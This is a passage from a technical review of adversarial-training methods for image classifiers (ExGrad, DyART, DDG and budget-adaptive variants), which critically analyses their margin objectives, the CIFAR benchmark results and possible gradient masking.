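Xu and colleagues ran FAB for 100 iterations per image and found a reliable boundary point for about 85% of images. The measurements leave out the rest, which may lie near more complicated parts of the boundary, where conflicts could be more or less common. The experiment also covers only training images. Test images aren't used to compute the updates, so the boundary could well move towards a larger share of them.

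*Does simple trump complex?* (2025), a comparison of strategies for making networks robust, reports that such searches require too much computation to use during training, especially on datasets with many classes such as CIFAR-100.

### ExGrad: testing an update before making it

*Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied a different conflict, between the clean and adversarial losses. It found that the gradients of the two losses conflict more as the attack budget grows. But even when the two gradients point in similar directions, following either one can shrink the margin of a particular image.

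Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ExGrad*, proposed judging candidate updates by their effect on margins instead. They use three gradients: one from the clean images, one from the attacked images, and one from adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). AWP is a method from 2020 that computes the gradient on attacked images after temporarily changing the network's weights in a way that raises the loss. For each batch, ExGrad works as follows:

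1. Attack the images with PGD and compute the three gradients.
2. Take a small trial step along the first gradient, a tenth of the normal step size, and record how the logit margin of every attacked image changes. Restore the weights and repeat for the other two.
3. Use these responses to predict the logit margins that any mixture of the three gradients would produce.
4. Choose the best mixture and make one real update with it.

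The mixture has coefficients β for the three gradients, which must add up to 1. A limit R on the length of β controls how far they may depart from an equal mixture. Within those limits, ExGrad maximises

$$\frac{1}{B} \sum_{j=1}^{B} \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\hat{m}_j(\beta)}{s_j}\right)$$

Here m̂_j is the predicted logit margin of attacked image j, s_j is the standard deviation of its logits, B is the batch size and σ is the logistic function. This objective gives more weight to images with small or negative margins. An image with a scaled margin of −2 has about seven times as much influence on the choice as one with a scaled margin of 2.

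The recorded response is close to the numerator of boundary speed, but ExGrad measures it at the attacked image instead of the nearest boundary point. ExGrad divides the response by s_j, which corrects for large logits, but doesn't divide by the steepness of the logit margin, so it doesn't correct for logits that change quickly around an image. A positive response therefore doesn't show that the image's distance to the boundary has grown. ExGrad also chooses only three numbers for the whole batch, so it can find a better compromise between images but can't adjust the update for each one.

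The coefficients can be negative. With R = 0.8, the clean gradient's coefficient was negative in 58.4% of batches in the first epoch and in nearly all batches soon afterwards. The combined update usually still reduced the clean loss, because the other two gradients point partly in the same direction as the clean gradient.

The table gives Ye, Zhou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results in percent, averaged over three runs.

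| Network | Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-4 | Standard | 83.00 | 53.41 | 49.12 |
| WideResNet-28-4 | AWP | 82.62 | 56.48 | 51.07 |
| WideResNet-28-4 | ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 83.75 | 56.51 | 51.25 |
| WideResNet-28-4 | ExGrad, R = 1.2 | 79.77 | 59.23 | 49.96 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Standard | 85.74 | 55.21 | 51.84 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | AWP | 86.13 | 58.52 | 53.51 |
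| WideResNet-34-10 | ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 85.30 | 58.97 | 53.98 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | ExGrad, R = 1.2 | 83.27 | 61.21 | 51.00 |

Most of the AutoAttack gain over standard training on CIFAR-10 comes from AWP. With R = 0.8, ExGrad adds 0.2 points on the smaller network and 0.5 on the larger one, which is similar to the variation between runs. The improvement on CIFAR-100 is more convincing. AutoAttack accuracy rises from 25.78% with AWP to 27.53% with ExGrad, and clean accuracy rises from 53.96% to 57.80%.

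Raising R to 1.2 increased accuracy under PGD but lowered it under AutoAttack, so the extra robustness to PGD doesn't extend to stronger attacks. This is probably because ExGrad measures its responses on images that PGD produced. For every method, Ye, Zhou and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on the test set, so all the accuracy figures are probably slightly too high.

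Measuring the responses for every batch may not be essential. With R = 1, fixing the coefficients at typical values of −0.326, 0.601 and 0.725 gave 58.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 58.95% for the full method. An epoch of ExGrad takes 1.45 times as long as one of AWP. The paper's diagnostics measure the coefficients and the direction of the update, but not how many images' margins each update shrinks, so it's unclear whether ExGrad reduces conflicting movement.

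## Dyna-CAT and DyART: raising the smallest margins first

ExGrad evaluates an update by its effect on the logits of attacked images. Xu and colleagues had already taken a more direct approach by including the margin itself in the training loss. They called this approach dynamical customized adversarial training (Dyna-CAT) in 2022 and dynamics-aware robust training (DyART) in 2023.

### Dyna-CAT's claim of fairness

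Xu, Sun and Huang presented Dyna-CAT in July 2022 as a spotlight paper at ICML's *Continuous Time Perspectives in Machine Learning* workshop. The name resembles Cheng and colleagues' CAT, but "customized" here refers to how the boundary moves. Dyna-CAT pushes the boundary away from the training images, faster where the margin is smaller. According to the paper, *Everyone Matters*, this produces "fairer robustness to individuals" and therefore better overall robustness in a network of limited capacity.

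Only the abstract of the paper appears to be public, and the fairness claim can't be checked because the abstract gives no figures and doesn't define fairness. Fairness could mean that each update increases small margins more than large ones, or that the trained network has more equal margins than one from standard adversarial training. A loss function can be designed to produce the first effect, but showing the second requires measurements on trained networks. In the abstract of DyART, published at ICLR the following year, Xu and colleagues claimed improved robustness at various perturbation sizes and no longer mentioned fairness.

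### A convex cost for each margin

DyART gives each correctly classified training image a cost that depends on its margin R:

$$h(R) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\alpha}\, e^{-\alpha R} & \text{if } R < r_0 \\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The cutoff r₀ is the margin beyond which training ignores an image, and α controls how strongly the loss prioritises enlarging small margins. Xu and colleagues chose a loss that decreases as the margin grows, so minimising it enlarges margins. They made it convex below the cutoff, so the same increase lowers the loss more for a small margin than for a large one. At margin R, the reduction per unit of margin is exp(−αR).

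The previous section's two examples on a line show what convexity does. One example is at 0.2, the other is at 0.5 and the threshold is at 0.3, so the margins are 0.1 and 0.2. If α is 3 and the cutoff is too large to matter, moving the threshold up lowers the first example's loss at a rate of 0.74 and raises the second's at a rate of 0.55, so training moves it up. The rates are equal at 0.35, where both margins are 0.15.

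The formula divides by zero at α = 0, but subtracting the constant 1/α, which doesn't affect training, gives an expression that approaches −R as α shrinks to zero. In this limit, training maximises the average of the margins below the cutoff, so all thresholds between the two examples are equally good. MMA has the same objective for correctly classified images if r₀ equals MMA's cap.

When α is very large, by contrast, the smallest margin dominates the sum, and the objective approaches maximising the smallest margin in the training set, which Ding and colleagues left to future work.

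More equal margins don't always mean higher robust accuracy. Moving the threshold from 0.3 to 0.35 protects both examples at a budget of 0.14, but lowers robust accuracy from 50% to zero at a budget of 0.16. At the larger budget, the second example's margin falls from 0.2 to below what it needs, while the first example's margin grows but is still too small. A convex cost therefore tends to help against weak attacks and can hurt against strong ones.

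### Finding the boundary during training

To apply this loss, DyART needs a nearby boundary point for every correctly classified image in every batch. It finds these points with the FAB attack, which Xu and colleagues had judged too slow in its usual form to run throughout training.

FAB treats the boundary as flat, moves to that flat boundary and repeats from there. Suppose that in the direction of the attack, the logit margin at a distance t from the image is 2 − t − t², so the boundary is at t = 1. At the image, the logit margin is 2 and falls at a rate of 1, so the first estimate is t = 2. There, the logit margin is −4 and falls at a rate of 5, which moves the estimate back to 1.2. The next step gives 1.01. With thousands of pixel values, there are many directions to choose from, so FAB also keeps pulling the search back towards the original image.

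FAB needs a lot of computation when there are many classes. With K classes, an image could cross into any of K − 1 wrong ones, and FAB has to approximate each of these boundaries to find the nearest. Every step therefore needs a separate gradient for each wrong class, which means nine on CIFAR-10 and 199 on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class set of photographs that Xu and colleagues also used.

DyART avoids this by merging the wrong classes into one smoothed score:

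$$\phi_\beta(x) = z^y(x) - \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{y' \neq y} e^{\beta z^{y'}(x)}$$

The points where φ_β is zero form the soft boundary, and searching for it needs only one gradient per step. MMA's smoothed logit margin is the same formula with β = 1, but DyART uses β = 5, which keeps the soft boundary much closer to the real one. If the two highest wrong logits are 1 and 0.5 and the others are negligible, the smoothed score is 1.474 with β = 1 and 1.016 with β = 5. The smoothed score exceeds the highest wrong logit by at most log(K − 1)/β, which is 0.44 on CIFAR-10 with β = 5.

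As in MMA, the smoothing can make DyART underestimate a margin but not overestimate it. The search can still overestimate it by stopping at a boundary point that isn't the nearest, so Xu and colleagues checked the quality of the points it found. The derivation of boundary speed suggests that φ_β should be almost zero at a good point, and that every pixel value that affects φ_β should differ from its original by the same amount.

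### The complete procedure

Because only correctly classified images have margins to enlarge, DyART begins with a burn-in period of ordinary training. After that, each batch goes through these steps:

1. Select the images that are on the correct side of the soft boundary.
2. Search for the nearest soft boundary point x̂ for each of them, and record its distance R.
3. Give each of these images a priority of exp(−αR), or zero if R is at least r₀.
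4. Update the network to lower the classification loss on the clean images and the cost of the margins together.

For a batch of n images, of which the m in the set B⁺ passed the first step, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \frac{\lambda}{m} \sum_{i \in B^+} h\big(R_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

The gradient of the cost follows from the margin gradient in the previous section:

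$$\nabla_\theta h(R) = -e^{-\alpha R}\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \phi_\beta(\hat{x})}{\lVert \nabla_x \phi_\beta(\hat{x}) \rVert_1}$$

Gradient descent moves against this gradient, which pushes the boundary outwards. The main settings were α = 3, r₀ = 16/255 and λ = 1000. λ may be so large because the margin gradients are small, since their denominator adds up the effects of 3,072 pixel values.

Like MMA, DyART uses each image's boundary point, however close that is, rather than a fixed perturbation budget. It stops pushing the boundary away from an image once the margin reaches a cutoff. The cutoff is twice the usual test budget of 8/255, so DyART keeps increasing the margins of images that are already safe at that budget. Later updates can then move the boundary back somewhat without making those images vulnerable.

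### Fewer shrinking margins

To test whether DyART reduces conflicting movement, Xu and colleagues repeated their one-step experiment. Starting from the same ordinarily trained network and the same batch, they computed the boundary speeds under an update from each method. Among images with margins below 4/255, 29.2% had a negative speed under standard adversarial training and 15.3% under DyART. They also followed both methods over whole training runs and concluded that DyART reduces the conflict.

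The one-step comparison is close to a best case for DyART. The experiment measures how much the margins grow, and DyART's loss includes those same margins. Both the loss and the measurement also rely on searches for nearby boundary points. An ordinarily trained network has very small margins, so standard adversarial training at 8/255 pushes most images far past the boundary. A partly robust network would be a harder test.

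Even so, cutting the share of vulnerable images that lose margin almost in half is a real improvement in the effect of a single update. About one in seven still loses margin because DyART also combines all the images into one update, which can raise the margins of some images while lowering those of others.

The preference for small margins can't explain much of the improvement. As the margin R rises from 0 to 4/255, the priority exp(−αR) falls only from 1 to 0.95 when α is 3, and to 0.88 when α is 8. DyART therefore gives images in this range nearly equal priority, so most of the improvement must come from computing the update at the boundary points and scaling it correctly.

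### How much does the priority contribute?

Across the whole range of margins, the priority is still mild. The table gives exp(−αR) for a few margins, with the cutoff at 16/255.

| Margin | α = 0 | α = 3 | α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2/255 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 15/255 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 20/255 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With α = 3, an image on the boundary has only about 20% more priority than one just below the cutoff, whereas GAIRAT's most and least vulnerable images differ in priority by a factor of thousands. The cutoff matters far more than this 20% difference, since priority drops from 0.83 to zero there.

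An update that shrinks a vulnerable image's margin to enlarge others can therefore still lower DyART's total cost. In the example from the section on MMA, an update changes margins of 2/255 and 10/255 to 1/255 and 13/255. This lowers the cost with α = 3 or α = 8, and would raise it only with α above about 28.

The denominator of the margin gradient can also outweigh the priority given to small margins. As in the section on MMA, an image whose logits change ten times as fast at the boundary gets a tenth of the weight in the correct gradient. For a linear classifier, a steeper slope at the same logit margin means a smaller margin, so the division reduces the weight of the more vulnerable image. This is correct for enlarging the average margin, but it works against raising the smallest margins first, and an α of 3 is too small to reverse a tenfold difference in weight.

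The ablation by Xu and colleagues agrees with this arithmetic. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 54.78% with α = 0, which gives small margins no priority, and 54.69% with α = 3, a difference of about nine test images in 10,000. With α = 8, accuracy rose at small budgets and fell at large ones, as expected from the two-example threshold. This suggests that a stronger priority makes the most vulnerable images more robust and others less so.

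In the same paper, DyART leads TRADES by only about 0.4 points at this budget with α = 3, and this lead doesn't depend on raising the smallest margins first.

MMA trailed DyART by more than ten points, although DyART with α = 0 has the same kind of objective for correctly classified images. The gap must come from how the two methods pursue that objective. DyART differs in its search, its correction for steepness, its lower cutoff, its burn-in period and its much larger weight on the margin loss. Xu and colleagues emphasise the correct gradient, but the comparison can't isolate its effect because all of these differ at once.

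### Taking DyART apart

Brooks, Davel and Mouton tried to separate these components in *Does simple trump complex?* (August 2025). They added parts of DyART to a simpler margin loss that Elsayed and colleagues introduced in 2018.

The simpler loss needs no search. It treats the boundary as flat and estimates the margin from the logits and gradients at the image itself:

$$\tilde{R}(x) = \frac{z^y(x) - z^{y'}(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x z^y(x) - \nabla_x z^{y'}(x) \rVert_1}$$

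Here y′ is a wrong class. This is FAB's first step, which gave a distance of 2 instead of 1 in the curved example above. The loss is max{0, γ − R̃}, where γ is the margin that training aims for. A misclassified image has a negative R̃, so its loss is larger than γ. The same formula therefore covers images on both sides of the boundary, while MMA and DyART need a separate term for misclassified images.

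Elsayed and colleagues treated the denominator as a constant, because differentiating it with respect to the network's weights would require second derivatives, which take too much computation. For a linear classifier, R̃ is exactly the margin, but treating the denominator as a constant still gives the wrong gradient. This is the same gradient that overstated the margin's growth by about 70% in the section on MMA.

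Brooks and colleagues trained VGG-16 networks on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and kept the other 5,000 training images for validation. They simplified both methods. Their version of Elsayed and colleagues' method enlarged margins only at the input and considered only the highest-scoring wrong class, whereas the original also enlarged margins inside the network and considered every wrong class. For DyART, they left out generated images and the averaging of weights during training. DyART was so slow that they first searched for good settings with three-epoch runs, then trained the ten best candidates for 200 epochs.

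The table gives test accuracy in percent at 8/255. For each method, it lists the version with the highest accuracy under APGD-CE, the part of AutoAttack that runs an improved PGD on the cross-entropy loss.

| Training | λ | Clean | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 89.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple margin loss | 25 | 87.35 | 14.29 | 0 |
| With burn-in | 25 | 86.44 | 27.64 | 0 |
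| With burn-in and exponential cost | 25 | 85.15 | 26.78 | 0 |
| With burn-in and exponential cost | 1000 | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
| With FAB search | 25 | 85.24 | 5.40 | 0 |
| With FAB search and soft boundary | 25 | 85.26 | 25.70 | 0 |
| DyART | 1000 | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |

Under APGD-CE alone, the simple loss with an exponential cost beats DyART by almost 16 points. Under the full AutoAttack, the simple loss has almost no robustness, while DyART loses only 0.28 points. The simple loss's apparent robustness clearly comes from gradient masking.

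The frozen denominator is a plausible explanation. Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves the margin unchanged, because the numerator and denominator of R̃ both grow tenfold. But the gradient of the loss treats the denominator as constant, so training keeps increasing the logits as if that increased the margin. Raising λ to 1000 would strengthen this effect. Very large logits make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, and APGD-CE relies on that gradient to find adversarial examples. Brooks and colleagues didn't report the size of the logits, so this explanation remains untested.

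DyART largely removes this incentive by computing its gradient at the boundary point, where the logit margin is zero and stays zero when the logits are scaled up. A slight incentive remains with the soft boundary, because larger logits move the soft boundary towards the real one, but it fades as the two boundaries get closer.

Brooks and colleagues' results give little support to their conclusion that penalising small margins more heavily is very beneficial. With λ = 25, switching to the exponential cost lowered accuracy under APGD-CE from 27.64% to 26.78%. Accuracy rose only when they also increased λ to 1000, and they didn't try the original linear cost at that weight. That gain almost entirely disappeared under AutoAttack, as did the benefit they report from burn-in. The exponential cost also had a nearly constant slope, because it used DyART's α of 3.

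Their conclusion that an accurate margin gradient greatly improves robustness fits the evidence better, since DyART was the only method in the table with substantial accuracy under AutoAttack. However, the nearest alternative, which used FAB and a soft boundary, also had a different cost function and a λ of 25, so the experiment doesn't isolate the gradient's effect. MMA ignores the steepness correction but computes its gradient at a boundary point, and its networks keep substantial accuracy under AutoAttack. Computing the gradient at the boundary instead of at the image may therefore be the essential step, and the correct scaling a refinement.

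DyART also did poorly on this network. Its clean accuracy was more than 16 points below that of ordinary training, and a DyART network selected for clean accuracy had 84.89% accuracy on unaltered images but only 0.01% under AutoAttack. Brooks and colleagues didn't train a network with standard adversarial training, but Cheng and colleagues had done so earlier, and their VGG-16's clean accuracy was about 7.5 points higher than DyART's. Cheng's group didn't use AutoAttack, so the robust figures aren't comparable, but the difference in clean accuracy suggests that DyART had no clear advantage here.

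### DyART with generated images

Xu and colleagues reported DyART's highest robust accuracy after adding generated images to the training set. With 10 million of these images, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 93.69% clean accuracy and 63.89% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy was about nine points higher than DyART's without generated images, a much larger gain than any choice of α produced.

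In the same month, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reported results for TRADES on the same architecture. It used images from a newer diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The networks in the table below are all WideResNet-28-10s, and the accuracies are percentages at 8/255.

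| Training | Generated images | Epochs | Batch size | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 1 million | 400 | 512 | 91.12 | 63.35 |
| TRADES | 1 million | 800 | 1,024 | 91.43 | 63.96 |
| DyART | 10 million | 1,200 | 1,024 | 93.69 | 63.89 |
| TRADES | 50 million | 1,600 | 2,048 | 92.27 | 67.17 |
| TRADES | 20 million | 2,400 | 2,048 | 92.44 | 67.31 |

TRADES matched DyART's robust accuracy with a tenth as many generated images and two thirds as many epochs. Wang and colleagues counted 50,000 images as one epoch however many they had generated, so a larger collection added variety without making an epoch longer. In the runs with 1 million generated images, they drew 30% of each batch from the original training set.

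DyART's clean accuracy was 2.3 points higher than the matching TRADES network's, so its balance of accuracy and robustness was different, not simply worse. Adjusting TRADES's coefficient β, which Wang and colleagues set to 5, can also trade some robustness for clean accuracy, and the two papers don't compare the methods at equal clean accuracy. The images and other training settings may also have differed. With 20 million images and twice as many epochs as DyART, TRADES was 3.4 points more robust and 1.25 points less accurate on clean images.

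These results are from 2023, and larger networks trained with a shared budget have since reached about 74%. DyART's gain from generated images shows that working directly on margins is compatible with large training sets. But on the one architecture that allows a comparison, TRADES reached the same robustness without searching for boundary points.

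## Distribution-aware Dynamic Guidance: weaker attacks on uncertain examples

DyART is slow because it searches for a boundary point near every image. Distribution-aware Dynamic Guidance (DDG), a method from April 2026, does no search. It attacks each image with a single gradient step and sets the attack budget by how confident the network is in the image's true class. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* presents DDG as a remedy for both the loss of clean accuracy and catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robustness.

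### Catastrophic overfitting

Fast adversarial training replaces PGD with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel value just once, in the direction that raises the loss. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in 6,954 seconds with PGD but only 1,902 with FGSM-RS, a version of FGSM that starts from a random point.

Accuracy under FGSM can suddenly jump while accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero, which *Fast is better than free* (2020) called catastrophic overfitting. This happens on both training and test images, so *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes it as overfitting to the weak attack rather than to the training images.

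Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded a network's accuracy under PGD falling from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Pan then retrained the network and saved its weights every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the single-step training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to zero, so the training attack no longer pointed towards successful perturbations. The training loss hardly changed, so nothing pushed the network back to its earlier state.

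In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a backdoor, a planted pattern that triggers a particular prediction. They argue that the FGSM perturbations come to contain a pattern that reveals the true class, and that the network learns to rely on this pattern. One of their networks, trained at 16/255, ended with 76.62% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD.

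The collapse affects some images earlier than others. Among 1,000 validation images, Pan found that 16% of the initially robust ones became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image did. These images started with smaller logit margins (median 1.02, versus 1.62 for the others). But images with small margins would probably become vulnerable first in any decline, so this doesn't show that small margins cause the collapse.

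### Changing the budget for one group at a time

The DDG experiments are better evidence about causes because they changed the attack on only some images. The researchers sorted each batch of 128 images into four groups by confidence, then raised the attack budget for one group to 16/255 and left the others at 8/255. Training remained stable when the highest-confidence group got the stronger attack, but was much more likely to collapse when the lowest-confidence group did. The network already misclassified most of the images in the lowest-confidence group.

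They then used 32 groups of four images each and changed one group's budget to 4/255 or 12/255. Lowering the budget for the least confident group raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points, accuracy under ten-step PGD by 0.47 and accuracy under the C&W attack by 0.41. Raising it for low-confidence images could make training collapse, even though the change affected only four images in each batch. Raising it for confident images improved robustness slightly but sometimes reduced clean accuracy.

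The collapses are more convincing than the two gains in robustness, which are under half a point. The paper also reports no variation between runs and no AutoAttack results for these networks.

### The budget rule

DDG ranks the images in each batch by confidence and gives the image with rank r_i the budget

$$\varepsilon_i = \varepsilon + \kappa\,\big[\tanh(r_i - \tau_1) - \tanh(\tau_2 - r_i)\big]$$

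The shared budget ε is 8/255 and κ is 2/255. The thresholds τ₁ and τ₂ add up to the batch size, so with 128 images and τ₁ = 8, τ₂ is 120. The rule then gives these budgets:

| Rank | Budget, in units of 1/255 |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 4.0 to 4.1 |
| 7 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 7.5 |
| 10 to 118 | 7.9 to 8.1 |
| 119 | 8.5 |
| 120 | 10.0 |
| 121 | 11.5 |
| 122 to 128 | 11.9 to 12.0 |

Only about eight images at each end of the ranking get a clearly different budget, and training on the other 110 or so is almost unchanged. The paper says it ranks images in descending order of confidence, but that order would give the weakest attacks to the most confident images. The formula gives weaker attacks to less confident images, as the paper describes, only if rank 1 is the least confident image.

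Because the rule uses ranks, the number of weakened attacks stays the same however well the network performs. If the attack fools the network on 50 images in a batch, about 42 of them still get the full 8/255 budget. An image's budget also depends on the other images in its batch, so it can jump from 4/255 to 8/255 between epochs. IAAT and CAT, by contrast, store a budget for each image and adjust it gradually.

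### Labels and smoothing

DDG also changes the training labels. It starts with a softened label ŷ that gives the true class most of the probability and divides the rest equally over all the classes. If the network classifies the attacked image correctly, DDG uses ŷ as it is. Otherwise it uses

$$\tilde{y} = \hat{y} + \gamma\,(1 - \text{Acc})\, y - \frac{1}{K}\, y_m$$

Here y is the original label, y_m marks the wrong class with the highest probability, K is the number of classes, Acc is the network's accuracy on the attacked batch, and γ is the softening factor used in ŷ. For example, with ten classes, a γ of 0.8 and 50% accuracy, the softened label gives the true class 0.82 and every other class 0.02. If the image is misclassified, the value for the true class rises to 1.22 and the value for the leading wrong class falls to −0.08.

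These numbers are no longer probabilities. Cross-entropy with an ordinary label stops lowering a wrong class's probability once it matches the label, but no probability can match −0.08, so training keeps lowering it until the image is classified correctly and DDG switches back to ŷ. The entries also add up to 1.3 instead of 1, which gives misclassified images more influence on the update. DDG therefore corrects the model's mistakes on the least confident images more strongly, even though it attacks those images more weakly.

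This follows another group experiment, which split each batch into eight groups by confidence. Subtracting 0.1 from the leading wrong class for the least confident group raised clean accuracy by 1.18 points on average and accuracy under PGD by 1.40, but left accuracy under C&W about the same. Doing the same for images of medium confidence made training unstable, possibly because images moved in and out of that group so quickly.

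The last component, a smoothing term, penalises the difference between the network's outputs at the attack's starting point and at its end point. The penalty has a weight of 1 for an image at the batch's largest budget and 2.33 for one at the smallest, plus 1.5 if the network misclassifies the attacked image. Pan warns that measuring the difference from the starting point instead of the clean image encourages the network to flatten the loss in just the direction the attack uses, which can cause gradient masking. However, one of Pan's runs with this design reached 49.85% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the design needn't be harmful.

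### A four-point gain that AutoAttack doesn't confirm

The table compares DDG with other methods on CIFAR-10, all using ResNet-18. TDAT is the 2024 method whose framework and settings DDG builds on. FGSM-PGI and FGSM-PGK are other one-step methods. The figures are percentages at 8/255, from the epoch with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD.

| Training | Clean | 10-step PGD | 50-step PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
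|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 83.69 | 47.66 | 45.96 | 46.10 | 42.80 |
| FGSM-PGI | 81.71 | 55.26 | 54.38 | 50.88 | 48.60 |
| FGSM-PGK | 81.52 | 56.14 | 55.36 | 50.90 | 48.94 |
| TDAT | 82.46 | 56.36 | 55.41 | 49.99 | 48.06 |
| DDG | 82.67 | 60.44 | 59.33 | 49.86 | 48.08 |

DDG beats TDAT by four points under PGD and by 0.02 points under AutoAttack, a difference of two test images in 10,000. FGSM-PGK is less accurate than DDG under PGD but more accurate under AutoAttack. The pattern is similar on CIFAR-100, where DDG is 0.9 points ahead of TDAT under PGD and 0.07 points behind under AutoAttack.

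The DDG paper attributes such gaps to the attacks' different aims. It describes PGD as pushing an image away from its true class towards any wrong class, and C&W as targeting the single class that is easiest to reach. Sharper class boundaries would then hinder PGD but give C&W a clearer direction.

That may well be how the attacks behave, but it doesn't make the network more robust. As with CAT, the gap means that PGD missed adversarial examples that C&W found. The explanation describes how PGD overestimates DDG's robustness, which is close to describing gradient masking.

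The label adjustment is a likely cause. Ma and colleagues found that defences which even out the predictions for the wrong classes can mislead PGD in the same way as label smoothing, and DDG pushes down the highest-scoring wrong class. When the DDG researchers increased the strength of this push from zero to 1.2 times its normal value, accuracy rose from 58.77% to 60.72% under ten-step PGD but fell from 51.02% to 49.89% under C&W. Removing the label adjustment altogether lowered accuracy under PGD and raised it under C&W. The DDG paper doesn't report the logit-rescaling test that exposed GAIRAT.

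DDG's AutoAttack result is still respectable for one-step training, and its accuracy barely changed between the best epoch and the last. That stability is weak evidence that DDG prevents catastrophic overfitting, because FGSM-RS didn't collapse in this comparison either. A budget of 16/255 would be a harder test, since FGSM-RS collapsed at that budget in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

Other fast methods do better without giving each example its own attack budget. Pan reached 50.45% under AutoAttack by resetting the network to a running average of its weights whenever its robustness on validation images dropped sharply. Part of the difference comes from the training recipe, since the same method, FGSM-PGI, scored 49.89% in Pan and Yao's benchmark and 48.60% in the DDG paper.

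### What the individual budgets contribute

The ablation removes one component of DDG at a time. The first two rows below show results from the best epoch. The paper labels the other two "Avg", but their figures for full DDG match its results from the last epoch.

| Training | Clean | 10-step PGD | 20-step C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDG, best epoch | 82.67 | 60.44 | 49.86 |
| Without individual budgets, best epoch | 81.70 | 59.54 | 49.58 |
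| DDG, last epoch | 82.84 | 59.70 | 50.01 |
| Without individual budgets, last epoch | 81.56 | 59.79 | 49.54 |

The clearest benefit is about one point of clean accuracy. The gain under PGD disappears by the last epoch, and the gain under C&W is at most half a point. The ablation doesn't include AutoAttack. As with IAAT, individual budgets seem to help clean accuracy more than robustness.

### Stronger attacks on confident images

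An earlier method with multi-step attacks has better evidence behind it. In 2024, Fakorede and colleagues set each budget from the probabilistic margin, the measure that MAIL uses, on the unaltered image:

$$\varepsilon_i = \varepsilon\, e^{\alpha\, \text{PM}(x_i)}$$

With α = 0.58, an image on the boundary gets the usual budget of 8/255, a confidently correct one gets up to 14.3/255, and a confidently wrong one gets as little as 4.5/255. A second version replaces the margin with the typical difference between the probability of the true class and those of the other classes. This measure is never negative, so no budget falls below 8/255. Both versions train at 4/255 for the first 80 of 110 epochs.

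| Network | Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 84.10 | 52.72 | 47.95 |
| ResNet-18 | Margin version | 83.78 | 56.25 | 49.96 |
| ResNet-18 | Spread version | 83.56 | 56.69 | 50.01 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Standard | 86.21 | 56.12 | 51.92 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Margin version | 86.82 | 59.18 | 54.16 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Spread version | 86.09 | 59.36 | 54.08 |

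More than half of the improvement under PGD remains under AutoAttack. Adding the margin version to TRADES also raised AutoAttack accuracy, by 1.8 points on the small network and 1.3 on the large one. The spread version does just as well without ever weakening an attack, so most of the benefit probably comes from strengthening attacks on confident images rather than weakening them on vulnerable ones.

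The long warm-up accounts for much of the clean accuracy. With α = 0.1, which keeps every budget close to 8/255, the large network still had 88.93% clean accuracy and 51.67% accuracy under AutoAttack. Raising α to 0.58 lowered clean accuracy by two points and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.5 points.

Fakorede and colleagues didn't test the same warm-up followed by a larger *shared* budget, so the gain could come from stronger attacks in general. A result in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) makes this less likely. They raised the shared budget in ReBAT, an existing method, to 10/255 late in training. AutoAttack accuracy rose only from 50.72% to 50.91%, and clean accuracy fell from 82.09% to 77.57%.

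### Are hard examples really under-trained?

Wang and Liu argue that the network has learned vulnerable examples too well, whereas GAIRAT and MAIL assume it hasn't learned them well enough. When they attacked test images on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the logits changed less on the images where the attack succeeded than on those where it failed. After ordinary training, with random noise in place of an attack, the order was reversed. They found the same pattern with two other datasets and architectures.

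They conclude that training has made the network ignore perturbations of the hard images, and that it therefore lacks the information it needs to move the boundary away from them. The measurement doesn't establish this. Suppose an attack lowers one image's logit margin from 1 to −1 and another's from 6 to 3. The first image's margin changes less, but only its classification flips, because it started closer to the boundary. A small change in the logits also doesn't mean that the network has learned an image well, and results on test images are weak evidence of how well it fits the hard images in the training set.

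The finding suggests that making the logits even more stable around hard images may not be enough, because their main problem is a small logit margin to begin with. This fits the DDG experiments, where stronger attacks on uncertain images did harm.

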